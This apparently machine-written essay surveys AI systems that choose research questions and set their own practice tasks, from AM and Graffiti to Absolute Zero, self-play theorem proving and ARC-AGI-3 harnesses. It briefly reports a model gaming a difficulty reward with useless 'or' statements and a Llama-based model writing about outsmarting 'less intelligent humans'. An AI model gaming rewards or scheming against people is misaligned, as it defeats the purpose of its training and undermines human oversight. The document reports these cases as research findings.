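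One of AM's rules was to look at extreme cases. Once AM had the concept of a divisor, this rule led it to numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two. AM then conjectured that every number factors into primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. Mathematicians already knew both ideas, though they were new to AM. AM could not prove anything, and Lenat found that it ran short of interesting tasks as it moved away from its starting concepts.

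In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that the rules Lenat had described did not fully account for AM's best-known discoveries. The same year Lenat and John Seely Brown proposed that AM had worked because it stored concepts as short programs in Lisp. The basic operations of Lisp are close to those of elementary mathematics, so a small change to a program often produced a sensible mathematical concept. Much of AM's apparent skill at choosing concepts therefore came from the language. A user could also name a concept, which raised its priority in AM. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, regards the underlying problem as unsolved: how a machine can change its own language of description and invent concepts its designers did not specify.

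In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston gave his program Graffiti a much simpler test for whether a conjecture was interesting. Graffiti made conjectures about graphs, which are sets of points with links between some of them. Each conjecture gave a limit on one quantity in terms of others. The program kept a conjecture only if it held for every graph in its collection and gave a tighter limit than all earlier conjectures for at least one of those graphs.

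Suppose the quantity is the independence number, the size of the largest set of points in which no two are linked. The program may use the number of points *n*, the fewest links at any point *d*, and the most links at any point *D*. Its collection has four graphs, and it considers four upper limits from left to right:

| Graph | Independence number | *n*/2 | *n* − *d* | *n* − 1 | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
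| Triangle | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Path of four points | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Star with four arms | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Pentagon | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The program rejects *n*/2 because it fails for the star. It keeps *n* − *d*, which holds for all four graphs. It discards *n* − 1, which also holds but is never lower than *n* − *d*. It keeps *D*, which is lower than *n* − *d* for the path and the pentagon.

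That last conjecture is false. In a path of five points, the two ends and the middle have no links between them, so the independence number is 3, while no point has more than two links. When someone supplies a counterexample like this one, the program drops the conjecture and adds the counterexample to its collection, which makes the next round of conjectures harder to refute.

Graffiti produced conjectures that mathematicians found worth their time. Paul Erdős worked on some of them, and in 1988 Fan Chung proved that the average distance between points in any connected graph is at most the independence number, which Graffiti had conjectured. This is good evidence that a machine can state new conjectures without anything like general intelligence. But Fajtlowicz chose the quantities and built the collection, and the rule measures only whether a conjecture adds information about known graphs,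 so it would also accept a sharp limit on a quantity that nobody cares about.

### Discovering theorems from axioms

*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) describes an agent that was given almost no human mathematics. It started with three axioms of propositional logic, which deals with words such as "not" and "implies", and one rule that allowed it to conclude Y from X and "X implies Y". It had no library of theorems and no problems to practise on. Proving even "A implies A" from these axioms takes five steps.

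The agent aims at a theorem it has reached before. If it arrives at a different one, that theorem becomes a future goal, and the steps that led to it become training data. At the end of each round, a rule selects theorems for a library, where the agent can use each one in a single step. The rule first discards special cases, then gives priority to theorems that the agent has found but has trouble proving again, because storing them saves the most work.

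The rule estimates the chance of proving a theorem again as (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of attempts and *m* the number of successes. A theorem proved once in 98 attempts gets 0.02, while one with no successes in two attempts gets 0.25. The first theorem gets priority despite its higher raw success rate, because there is much better evidence that it is hard.

After six rounds, the agent had found tens of thousands of theorems and put 38 in its library. It had proved 30% of a set of 30 textbook problems. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, solved about 23%, but it had one attempt at each problem, while the agent made more than 200,000 attempts per round. More interestingly, GPT-5 did better when Ota and colleagues gave it the library. One entry that helped was not among the textbook problems, and it is hard to tell from reading it that it would be useful.

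So a system can develop a workable sense of which theorems are useful without learning it from people. But "useful" here means only that a theorem helps to prove others. Propositional logic also has no open questions of the usual kind, since a routine procedure can decide whether any statement in it is true.

### Choosing problems from the literature

The research literature already contains many open questions. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) describes a system built to find and attempt such questions in Banach space theory, the study of spaces, often with infinitely many dimensions, in which every vector has a length. A script searched papers for phrases such as "we ask" and "we do not know" and ranked the papers partly by their authors' affiliations and references to central work. Agents using OpenAI models then read the passages and selected the questions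 that looked approachable.

People reviewed 41 of the claimed solutions, verifying 31 and rejecting ten. Another 228 claimed proofs or counterexamples, from a run covering 1,433 papers, were still waiting for review. The 76% success rate among the reviewed claims may not apply to the unreviewed ones, because people chose which claims to check. In 256 other cases, the agents found that existing work already answered the question, at least by implication.

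Acuaviva and Acuaviva call the ranking a triage device, not a measure of importance, and say the questions it finds are often not central to the field. The five more substantial problems came from people. Two other mathematicians suggested four, and Antonio Acuaviva supplied the fifth. The model produced essentially correct proofs of four of the five and the main structure of a proof of the other, so it could solve harder problems than the search was designed to find. Nobody tested whether it would have picked those five from a long list, which would have been a fairer test of its judgement. The project is consistent with King's view that people are still better at identifying questions that are "important rather than merely tractable", but doesn't establish it.

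While working on other tasks, the agents also reported 18 possible gaps in proofs in published papers or in the project's earlier output, though nobody had asked them to look for gaps. Doubting a published argument without being prompted is a modest way of raising a question, but nobody has independently confirmed that the gaps are real.

### A request for the Riemann hypothesis

A better-known result from August 2026 also came from a task with a different goal. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. It failed (Alpöge and Claude succeeded three months later), but it found a theorem about how many of the zeta function's zeros satisfy the hypothesis.

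Mathematicians had been raising this proportion for decades. Norman Levinson proved in 1974 that more than a third of the relevant zeros have real part ½, and Brian Conrey raised the figure to two fifths in 1989. By 2026 it was 41.6%. Claude raised it to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026).

In the first session, Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are copies of the model working on parts of the task. Two developed the main ideas, 13 contributed to them, 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. The subagents ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. The two sessions produced 31 million output tokens. Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement, such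 as "keep going".

The proof combines a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri with recent work by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh. Hugh Montgomery's 1973 methods for studying the zeros assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and the four mathematicians had shown how to use them without that assumption. Claude set up a quadratic form, a kind of function that can be positive in some directions and negative in others. Zeros on the line give positive directions, and zeros off it give negative ones. Claude then used totals that mathematicians can calculate to show that many directions must be positive.

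A simple inequality gives a rough idea of the method. If some numbers have a positive sum *S* and their squares add up to *Q*, then at least *S*²/*Q* of them are positive. Take eight numbers equal to 1 and two equal to −1. The sum is 6 and the squares add up to 10, so at least 3.6 of the numbers, and therefore at least four, are positive. The true number is eight, but the inequality guarantees at least four using only the two totals. Anthropic says the decisive step was to handle the positive and negative parts together instead of separating them.

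Subagents searched for counterexamples, proved the result again from scratch, and downloaded 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found it. Claude also recommended that a human number theorist check the work, and Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman did. Conrey and Dan Goldston also examined the paper at short notice. Claude and another employee produced a Lean proof that passed comparator.

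This is good evidence that a model can recognize a valuable result when the original goal is out of reach. Claude moved, without being told to, from a target that was impossible at the time to one that experts cared about. But the proportion of zeros on the line was a famous problem with a published record to beat, so Claude did not have to work out that an improvement would matter. The persistence also came from Sumner, since the project would have ended with 650 failures if he had not made a second request.

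### Research without a proof checker

Agents that had to judge their own progress in AI research did much worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when tabular data has changed in character since a model was trained. The papers were not online, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. One of each paper's original authors then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

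Both authors rejected the agents' papers. The persona paper scored 2 out of 6 overall and the other scored 1. They did better on originality, scoring 3 and 2 out of 4. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help on the research. They also proposed hypotheses similar to the authors' own early ideas, but they rejected good hypotheses after small, weak experiments. The agent on the persona project planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five.

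Each agent started with its most ambitious hypothesis and gave up too quickly, which left it with the least interesting one. One agent tested a few signals inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed its paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the project. Both spent less than half of the money they had for model use.

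The zeta project also nearly ended because the model gave up early. A person with no special knowledge told it to continue, and numerical checks could quickly show whether an idea was worth pursuing. The agents in AI research had neither advantage. Kirgis and colleagues extended the deadline by 24 hours, but that was not enough to fix either paper.

The study is small, and its reviewers may have been too harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. However, both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough for rejection. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, though newer models may do better. The questions came from the original papers, so the study shows weak judgement about how to pursue a question but doesn't test whether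 the agents could have posed one.

Companies still leave the choice of research questions to people. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, it said that "people still set our research priorities". Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, similarly writes that in the most automated projects, people define the objective, prompt the system and supervise it. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that people do the hard part when they select a problem and give it a definite structure, and that a general system would have to do this itself.

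That is a reasonable demand, but the division of labour is weak evidence about the models' ability, because a company has good reasons to keep control of its priorities even if its models could set sensible ones. A better test would let models and experts each choose from the same set of problems, then compare whose choices led to better work.

### Deutsch's and Hassabis's tests

In September 2025, David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who has long argued that language models are not generally intelligent, accepted a test of whether an AI can find good questions. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked whether a future model would convince him if it solved quantum gravity and could explain how, which problems it had been thinking about and why it had chosen them. Deutsch agreed that it would. He gave the example of Einstein, because we know both the theory of relativity and why Einstein worked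 on it.

The request for reasons helps separate a chosen problem from an assigned one. Claude could truthfully explain its theorem about the zeros by saying that Sumner had asked for the Riemann hypothesis and this was what it could prove, but that answer wouldn't satisfy Deutsch. The test's weakness is that a language model can write a convincing account of its motives whether or not they influenced the work. To check that account, an examiner would need the full record of the project, including the problems the model considered and dropped.

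Demis Hassabis has proposed a test that depends less on the system's own account. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said that a system that succeeded would be AGI. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader version that tests whether AI can independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs.

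Hassabis's version is a poor test of asking questions because its training data runs to 1911. Einstein proposed in 1907 that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and in 1911 he published a calculation showing that gravity bends light. A system that had read the physics of 1911 would already have his question and some of his reasoning. Finding general relativity would still be an extraordinary achievement, but the test would measure originality better if the training data stopped before 1907.

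Some researchers have built models that such a test would need. Michael Hla trained a model with 3.29 billion weights on text from before 1900. He then used reinforcement learning to train it to reason about observations that contradict the physics of the time, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports a score of 0.58 on a physics evaluation for one version and says a later version does better. This is the closest attempt so far to run the experiment, but the prompts identify which observations matter. Physicists in 1900 had thousands of results to consider, and part of the achievement was to see which few the old theories could not explain.

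*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, has the same limitation. It turns landmark discoveries into puzzles without their usual technical terms, so that a model cannot simply recite the answer, but whoever writes the puzzle has already framed the question.

Later knowledge also gets into the training data. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* acknowledges that Hla's standard base model included some text from after 1900, and he trained a separate version without it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model, with 13 billion weights, trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) points out that this model can nevertheless name the US president in 1936. An old book may include a modern library's notes or an editor's introduction, and a model can also learn from those.

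Luo and colleagues took unusual care to prevent this. They removed library stamps and editorial notes, and when they trained their model to follow instructions, they allowed answers to use only words from the historical source and a short list of common function words. But they had 54 billion tokens of text, which is tiny by modern standards. Their model got 43% on easy school science questions, compared with 77% for a smaller modern model. If a model like this failed to discover relativity, the most likely explanation would be that it was bad at physics. Nobody has built the model that a convincing test needs, one that is strong at reasoning but has no information about the twentieth century.

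### Why the quality of a question is hard to score

A kernel can check a proof in minutes, but no comparable check exists for the value of a question. That value depends on what people learn by pursuing the question, which may take decades to become clear. It also depends on the alternatives, since a good question may still be a poor use of a year if a better one is available. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that real breakthroughs require someone to challenge what they have learned. His example is Copernicus, who contradicted nearly everything he had been taught, the equivalent of an AI model's training data. Experts may reject such a question because it conflicts with accepted knowledge, which is also what makes it valuable.

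Expert judgement is noisy even for finished work. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Both figures can be true because the conference accepts only about a quarter of submissions. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they disagree on 25, they have only 12 or 13 accepted papers in common.

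In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared research ideas from people and from a language model. They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, some to write ideas and some to review both sets without knowing the source. On average, the reviewers gave the model's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84. The model's ideas seemed slightly less feasible. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on each topic were distinct.

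In a 2025 study, the same researchers tested whether the ideas worked. They randomly assigned the model's and the humans' ideas to 43 experts, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. New reviewers graded the papers blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's advantage disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

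Reviewers had evidently given the model credit for proposals that sounded new but had problems that showed up only in practice. The models were from 2024, so the result is poor evidence about what current systems can do. It is much better evidence that a study will probably overrate new AI ideas if it asks experts to rate them without trying them.

This also makes it hard to train models to ask better questions. If a developer rewards ideas that reviewers like on paper, the model will learn to write attractive proposals. Rewarding ideas that succeed would be better, but grading 43 ideas in the 2025 study took more than 4,300 hours of expert work, and a short paper is little evidence of whether a question will matter in twenty years.

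## Learning from tasks the system sets itself

A learner that sets its own tasks also has to find good questions, but a good exercise is easier to recognize than a good research question. An exercise only has to teach the learner something, and a test soon afterwards can often show whether it did.

A system that directs its own learning has to choose a task, practise it, judge the results and decide when to stop. A man teaching himself to bake does all four when he decides that his bread is too dense, bakes several loaves with wetter dough, cuts each one open to check it, and turns to something else when the bread is good enough. Remembering next year how wet the dough should be is a separate ability, because someone with a poor memory can still direct his own practice.

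In ordinary training, a language model only practises, and people do the rest.

### Curiosity and self-set goals

Engineers were trying to build systems that choose their own tasks long before language models. One approach is a curiosity reward, which a system receives for encountering things it can't yet predict. The simplest version has a well-known flaw. A robot rewarded for every failed prediction can collect rewards forever by watching random static on a television. A better rule rewards improvement in prediction. If the robot's error about a new toy falls from 0.9 to 0.5, it receives a reward of 0.4, but it receives nothing for the static, where its error stays at 0.9. This rule also gives the robot a reason to stop playing with a toy it has mastered, since its predictions can no longer improve.

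In another approach, one agent sets goals for a second. In a method that Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2017, one copy of an agent does something in a simple environment, and a second copy has to repeat or undo it. The first copy gets more reward when the second takes longer than the first did, so it looks for tasks that are easy for itself and hard for the second. Every task is possible, because the first copy has just done it. However, the goals in such experiments were mostly places to reach or objects to move.

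Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero train by playing against themselves. The opponent is always at about the right level, and the rules of the game determine who won. Outside games, a system that trains itself also has to invent suitable tasks.

### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write its own exercises about short Python programs and then solve them. Each exercise involves a program, an input and its output, and the model has to work out one of the three.

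For example, a program might add up the even numbers in a list, so that the list 3, 4, 10 gives 14. In a deduction exercise, the solver sees the program and the list and has to predict 14. In an abduction exercise, it sees the program and the output 14 and has to find a list that produces it, such as one containing only 14. In an induction exercise, it sees a few inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write a program that also handles examples it hasn't seen.

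A round of training goes roughly like this:

1. The training software shows the model some of its earlier exercises and asks for a different one of a given type.
2. Python runs the proposed program. The software rejects it if it crashes, gives different results on two runs, or uses certain packages that could damage the machine. Otherwise the program's output settles the right answer.
3. The model attempts the exercise several times, and Python checks its answers.
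4. The model earns one reward for solving exercises and another for proposing them.
5. Reinforcement learning uses both rewards to adjust the same set of weights, and valid exercises join the stock for later rounds.

If the solver succeeds in a fraction *s* of its attempts, the proposer's reward is 1 − *s*, or zero if the solver never succeeds. The reward is therefore highest for exercises that the solver can only just do. In eight attempts, one success gives a reward of 0.875, seven give 0.125, and eight give zero.

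Zhao and colleagues call this a learnability reward, but it measures only difficulty. Suppose an exercise depends on a long multiplication, and the solver gets it right only once in eight tries because of arithmetic slips. The proposer earns 0.875 even if practice would not reduce the slips. The better kind of curiosity reward depends on progress, so it would not keep rewarding such an exercise.

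The training still worked well. It raised the average score of a 7-billion-weight version of the open model Qwen2.5, already specialized in code, from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics benchmarks. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 problems that people had collected, scored 48.6. More surprisingly, the mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although every exercise was about code. Models trained on large collections of mathematics problems still did better on mathematics, averaging up to 45.8.

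It is less clear how much the model gained by learning to choose its exercises. In a version based on the general Qwen model, Zhao and colleagues switched off parts of the method to see what each contributed:

| Version | Overall average |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.8 |
| Full method | 46.8 |
| Solver trained, proposer only prompted | 45.4 |
| Proposer not shown earlier exercises | 43.8 |

The version that never trained the proposer kept 80% of the gain (5.6 of 7 points). Showing the proposer earlier exercises so that it would vary new ones helped more than training it with the reward. Most of the improvement came from practising varied exercises with reliable answers, which a model could write before learning anything about which ones suited it.

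The "zero" in the name means that people supplied no exercises or answers. They still supplied a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing and code, as well as Python, the three types of exercise, the prompts and the reward rule. The gains depended heavily on the starting model, growing from 5.7 points for one with 3 billion weights to 13.2 for one with 14 billion. A version based on Meta's Llama model wrote, while reasoning about an exercise, that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One strange sentence is hard to interpret, but Zhao and colleagues took it as a reason to keep supervising such systems.

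Practice of this kind also seems better at sharpening skills than at adding knowledge. *SE-Bench* (2026) tested whether models could absorb unfamiliar software documentation. Absolute Zero's method failed completely, but the model scored 22.5% when it instead imitated worked answers to exercises it had written itself. The model could therefore write useful exercises, and the failure came from how it learned from them.

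### Whether the loops keep improving

When a model trains on exercises it sets itself, the gains tend to level off, even though it could in principle go on setting harder ones forever. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites several methods whose gains stall or reverse over many rounds. Once a model has learned what it can from its exercises, more training mostly teaches it to imitate its own output. A self-directed learner would notice this and stop or look for new material, but in these experiments people normally decide how long training lasts.

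Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* by running a loop for much longer than earlier studies had. They gave 3,323 problems in Lean to a solver, a theorem prover with 7 billion weights. For each problem the solver had not yet solved, a second copy of the model, the conjecturer, wrote a simpler related problem for the solver to practise on.

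When Bailey and colleagues rewarded the conjecturer only for difficulty, as Absolute Zero does, it eventually exploited the reward by writing statements with long, convoluted conclusions, such as "A or B or C or D". More than 80% of its problems ended up with an "or" in the conclusion, compared with fewer than 10% of the original problems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver could prove many of these statements, but practising on them did little to help it with the problems the researchers wanted it to solve.

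The remedy was a third copy of the model, the guide, which scores each practice problem for relevance and clarity. The conjecturer's reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by this score. If the solver succeeds in two of eight tries, the difficulty reward is 0.75, so the problem earns about 0.68 if the guide scores it 0.9 and 0.15 if the guide scores it 0.2. The easiest 30% of problems in each batch earn nothing. With the guide, the practice problems stayed about as short and simple as the originals throughout the run.

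After 200 rounds, the small model had solved more of the problems than a related model with 671 billion weights. The comparison was uneven, because the small model had trained on the same problems for millions of attempts, while the large one had only four attempts at each. The loop also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, which is better evidence that the method helps.

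The loop still levelled off. Bailey and colleagues estimated from the shape of the curve that it would eventually solve 67.1% of the problems with the guide and 65.5% without it. The guide therefore raised the estimated ceiling by only 1.6 points, and the estimates themselves vary by about 1.1 points depending on which data are used. Some of the remaining third may be impossible to prove because of errors in translating the problems into Lean, but probably not all of it.

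In one variation, the conjecturer did not see the unsolved problems and had no guide, and the solver did no better with its exercises than without them. In another, Bailey and colleagues stopped training the conjecturer, and the solver soon mastered everything it could offer. Continuing to train the part that sets exercises therefore helped, as it had in Absolute Zero. But people directed the learning by choosing the 3,323 problems and writing the guide's scoring instructions, which they did after reading generated problems and looking for flaws.

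### Exercises without a reliable answer

Python and Lean check the answers in these systems, as they do for the checkable rewards used elsewhere in training. Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Learn By Asking Themselves Questions* relays a Wired report that names this reliance on automatic checking as Absolute Zero's main limitation and suggests that a model might one day judge whether an agent had done an office chore correctly. Zilong Zheng, who helped develop Absolute Zero, told Wired that going beyond human teaching would be "kind of a way to reach superintelligence".

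Several later systems don't use a program to check answers. Some have the model answer a question many times and treat the most common answer as correct, which can reinforce mistakes. If five of eight attempts give 12 and three give the correct answer, 15, training rewards the five wrong attempts. Eventually all eight may give the same wrong answer, and the system will appear perfectly consistent.

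Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found in *Survive or Collapse* that the choice of exercises can matter more here than the reward. A strict filter on which exercises entered training kept the loop stable under every reward they tried, including one based only on agreement among the solver's answers. Without the filter, none of the rewards kept it stable. Counterintuitively, when the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself, the loop collapsed faster if the proposer had access to the true answers, because clean exercises let the solver settle on a consistent mistake more quickly.

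A strict filter was enough by itself to prevent collapse. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) therefore overstates the role of the reward when it summarizes this work as showing that collapse is the default if either the filter or the reward fails. But someone has to design the filter, and it is much harder to write one that selects good exercises in law or history than one that checks whether a program runs.

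In *SCOPE*, Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried open-ended tasks with no single right answer. The model writes a task from a document, and a frozen copy of the original model writes marking criteria from the same document and grades the answers. Scores on open-ended benchmarks rose by up to 10.4 points, and the gains roughly matched or exceeded those from training on about 9,000 human-selected prompts. The quality of the marking criteria limited the gains. Because the frozen copy never improves, it will presumably become unable to grade the answers well if the model answering the tasks keeps getting better.

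*Learning What to Practice* (2026) compares several other successors and describes one, DiagEvo, that records the recurring causes of its errors and writes new questions aimed at them. This is closer to what a sensible student does than a reward for difficulty is. The main designs differ in what they take from outside:

| System | Tasks the model writes | What judges the answer | Main outside material |
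|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Exercises about short programs | Python | One trivial program to start from |
| Agent0 | Tasks that call for tools | The model's most common answer | The tools |
| SPICE | Questions about documents | Answers drawn from the documents | A collection of documents |
| SCOPE | Open-ended tasks about documents | A frozen copy of the model | A collection of documents |
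| Bailey and colleagues' system | Simpler versions of unsolved theorems | Lean | 3,323 target theorems |

All five also start from a model trained largely on human writing and use reward rules that people wrote. They choose exercises only within a subject that is set for them.

### The case for learning from experience

Zhao and colleagues end by welcoming readers to "the era of experience", a phrase from a 2025 essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They argued that imitating people cannot take AI much beyond what people already know, and that developers have used most of the high-quality human text. An agent that acts in the world produces its own data, and as it improves, it reaches situations it can learn more from. Their example was AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal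 proofs written by people and then generated about 100 million more.

They also wanted rewards to come from the consequences of a system's actions. Someone who approves a cake recipe after reading it is only guessing how the cake will taste, and a system that learns from such approval can't discover a recipe that the judge would wrongly reject. The system could learn more from people who had eaten the cake. Similarly, a health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate, and a language tutor from exam results, over months or years instead of a single conversation.

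The argument is strong where results come quickly. A system that can test a program every ten seconds gets 8,640 results a day. A health assistant that must wait three months to see whether a plan worked gets four results a year from each user, and a new job or a bout of flu may also have affected those results. Simulations can speed this up, but only for things people already understand well enough to simulate.

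A second reply is that a person still has to choose the reward when a system learns from experience. If the reward is for lowering heart rate, the system may find a way to lower it that does the user no good. In a much simpler setting, Bailey and colleagues' conjecturer similarly produced useless "or" statements to meet the demand for difficulty. Silver and Sutton allowed for this problem by having users correct the reward as they go, which is sensible but brings human judgement back into the process.

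AlphaProof and Absolute Zero also started from human work, and Absolute Zero improved more when it started from a better model. This suggests that learning from human work and learning from experience complement each other for now. It doesn't refute Silver and Sutton, since people also learn from books before they learn from experience.

### Learning a game without instructions

The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 test whether AI systems can learn from experience in an unfamiliar place. Each game gives the player a grid and some actions but doesn't explain what the actions do or how to win. A player might press a key and see a block move, find that some cells stop it, and notice that a gate opens when the block touches a certain shape. Later levels build on the rules of earlier ones. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior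 knowledge solved all 135 games.

The AI's score on each level is the number of actions a person needed divided by the number the AI needed, squared, with a maximum of 1. If the person took 12 actions and the AI took 20, the AI scores (12/20)², or 36%. An AI that tries everything therefore scores very low, although there is no limit on how long it can think between actions. Later levels count more toward the total score.

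The person in this formula is the second-best of ten first-time players, so an average person would not score 100%. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A system could also score 50% by solving all of the games with too many actions, so the score isn't the share of games solved.

The best model scored 0.37% when ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, released it in March 2026. An April revision of its paper raised the best score to 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, beating the record of 7.8% set by GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 rewrote some games as algebra and solved five that no model had solved before.

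Some of this progress may reflect training on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Opus 5 was the first Claude model Anthropic developed after the format became public. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It stated the hidden rules of one familiar kind of puzzle before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with targeted training, though his test can't show what training Anthropic used.

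GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and that it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules with its own shorthand for tracking the position. EconoTimes (2026) still gave the same two scores at the end of October.

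In these games, at least, the best model needs less practice than a typical person, whereas LeCun complained that machines need far more. Driving is harder to learn in many ways. A system playing a grid game doesn't have to interpret blurred images, and its mistakes can't injure anyone.

### Why one model has two scores

With the standard harness, Astra can carry any notes it writes from one action to the next. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses the record when it gets too long.

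| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |

The amount of reasoning the model does strongly affects its score with the standard harness but hardly matters with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. A likely explanation is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again at every turn.

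OpenAI had already found this with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many tokens. Some reports compare the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.16%, but the public games seem to be easier, since Sol's official score on the private games was 7.8%, compared with 13.3% on the public ones.

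A harness can also supply knowledge that the model would otherwise have to learn. Using a harness that people had written for one particular game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, the test's creator, therefore rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he was content for companies to use different settings if they published them along with the cost.

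By that standard the 99.9% is legitimate. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a test that erases a model's reasoning measures something other than how well it learns. But the 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with the earlier official scores, because the standard harness treats every model the same way. The lower score also reveals a weakness in how Astra chose what to write down. It could write notes for itself, and with the right notes it should have scored nearly as well after the rest of its reasoning was erased.

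Other harnesses may have raised scores as much. Strands Agents, which makes one, says Opus 5 used it to complete every level and score 99.95%. This vendor figure would need an independent check on unfamiliar games. If it holds up, Opus 5 could already learn these games in July, and its official score mostly measured how poorly it performed without a memory.

Whichever harness is used, AI systems can now learn an unfamiliar environment without instructions, at least when it is small and tidy. The games test only part of self-directed learning, though. ARC Prize lists goal-setting among the abilities it measures, but this means working out the goal a designer has hidden in the game. The player doesn't choose what to learn, and the game confirms success by moving to the next level. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call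 this AGI yet".

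## Keeping what has been learned

Working out the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game normally doesn't change a model's weights, so the next day the model has to work out the rules again unless the harness saved something about them. Most people would remember at least part of what they had learned.

### Why the weights stay fixed

Developers could keep training a model after its release, but they have good reasons not to. Training takes expensive equipment and can damage earlier abilities, and *Learning on the Job* (2026) points out that every update also requires new evaluations and safety checks. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM architect, adds in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that people trust fixed weights because a system that worked yesterday should work today. A model that never stopped learning might behave differently for different users.

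One set of weights also usually serves many customers. If each conversation changed the weights, one company's mistakes or private information could turn up in the answers another company receives. A separate set for each customer would prevent that, but the developer would have to store and test every one.

Most of what carries over from one task to the next is therefore text that the harness saves. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes two current products, Claude Cowork and Codex, as having preset procedures for storing memories and reusable skills, while giving the agent some choice about what to keep.

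### Notes and long contexts

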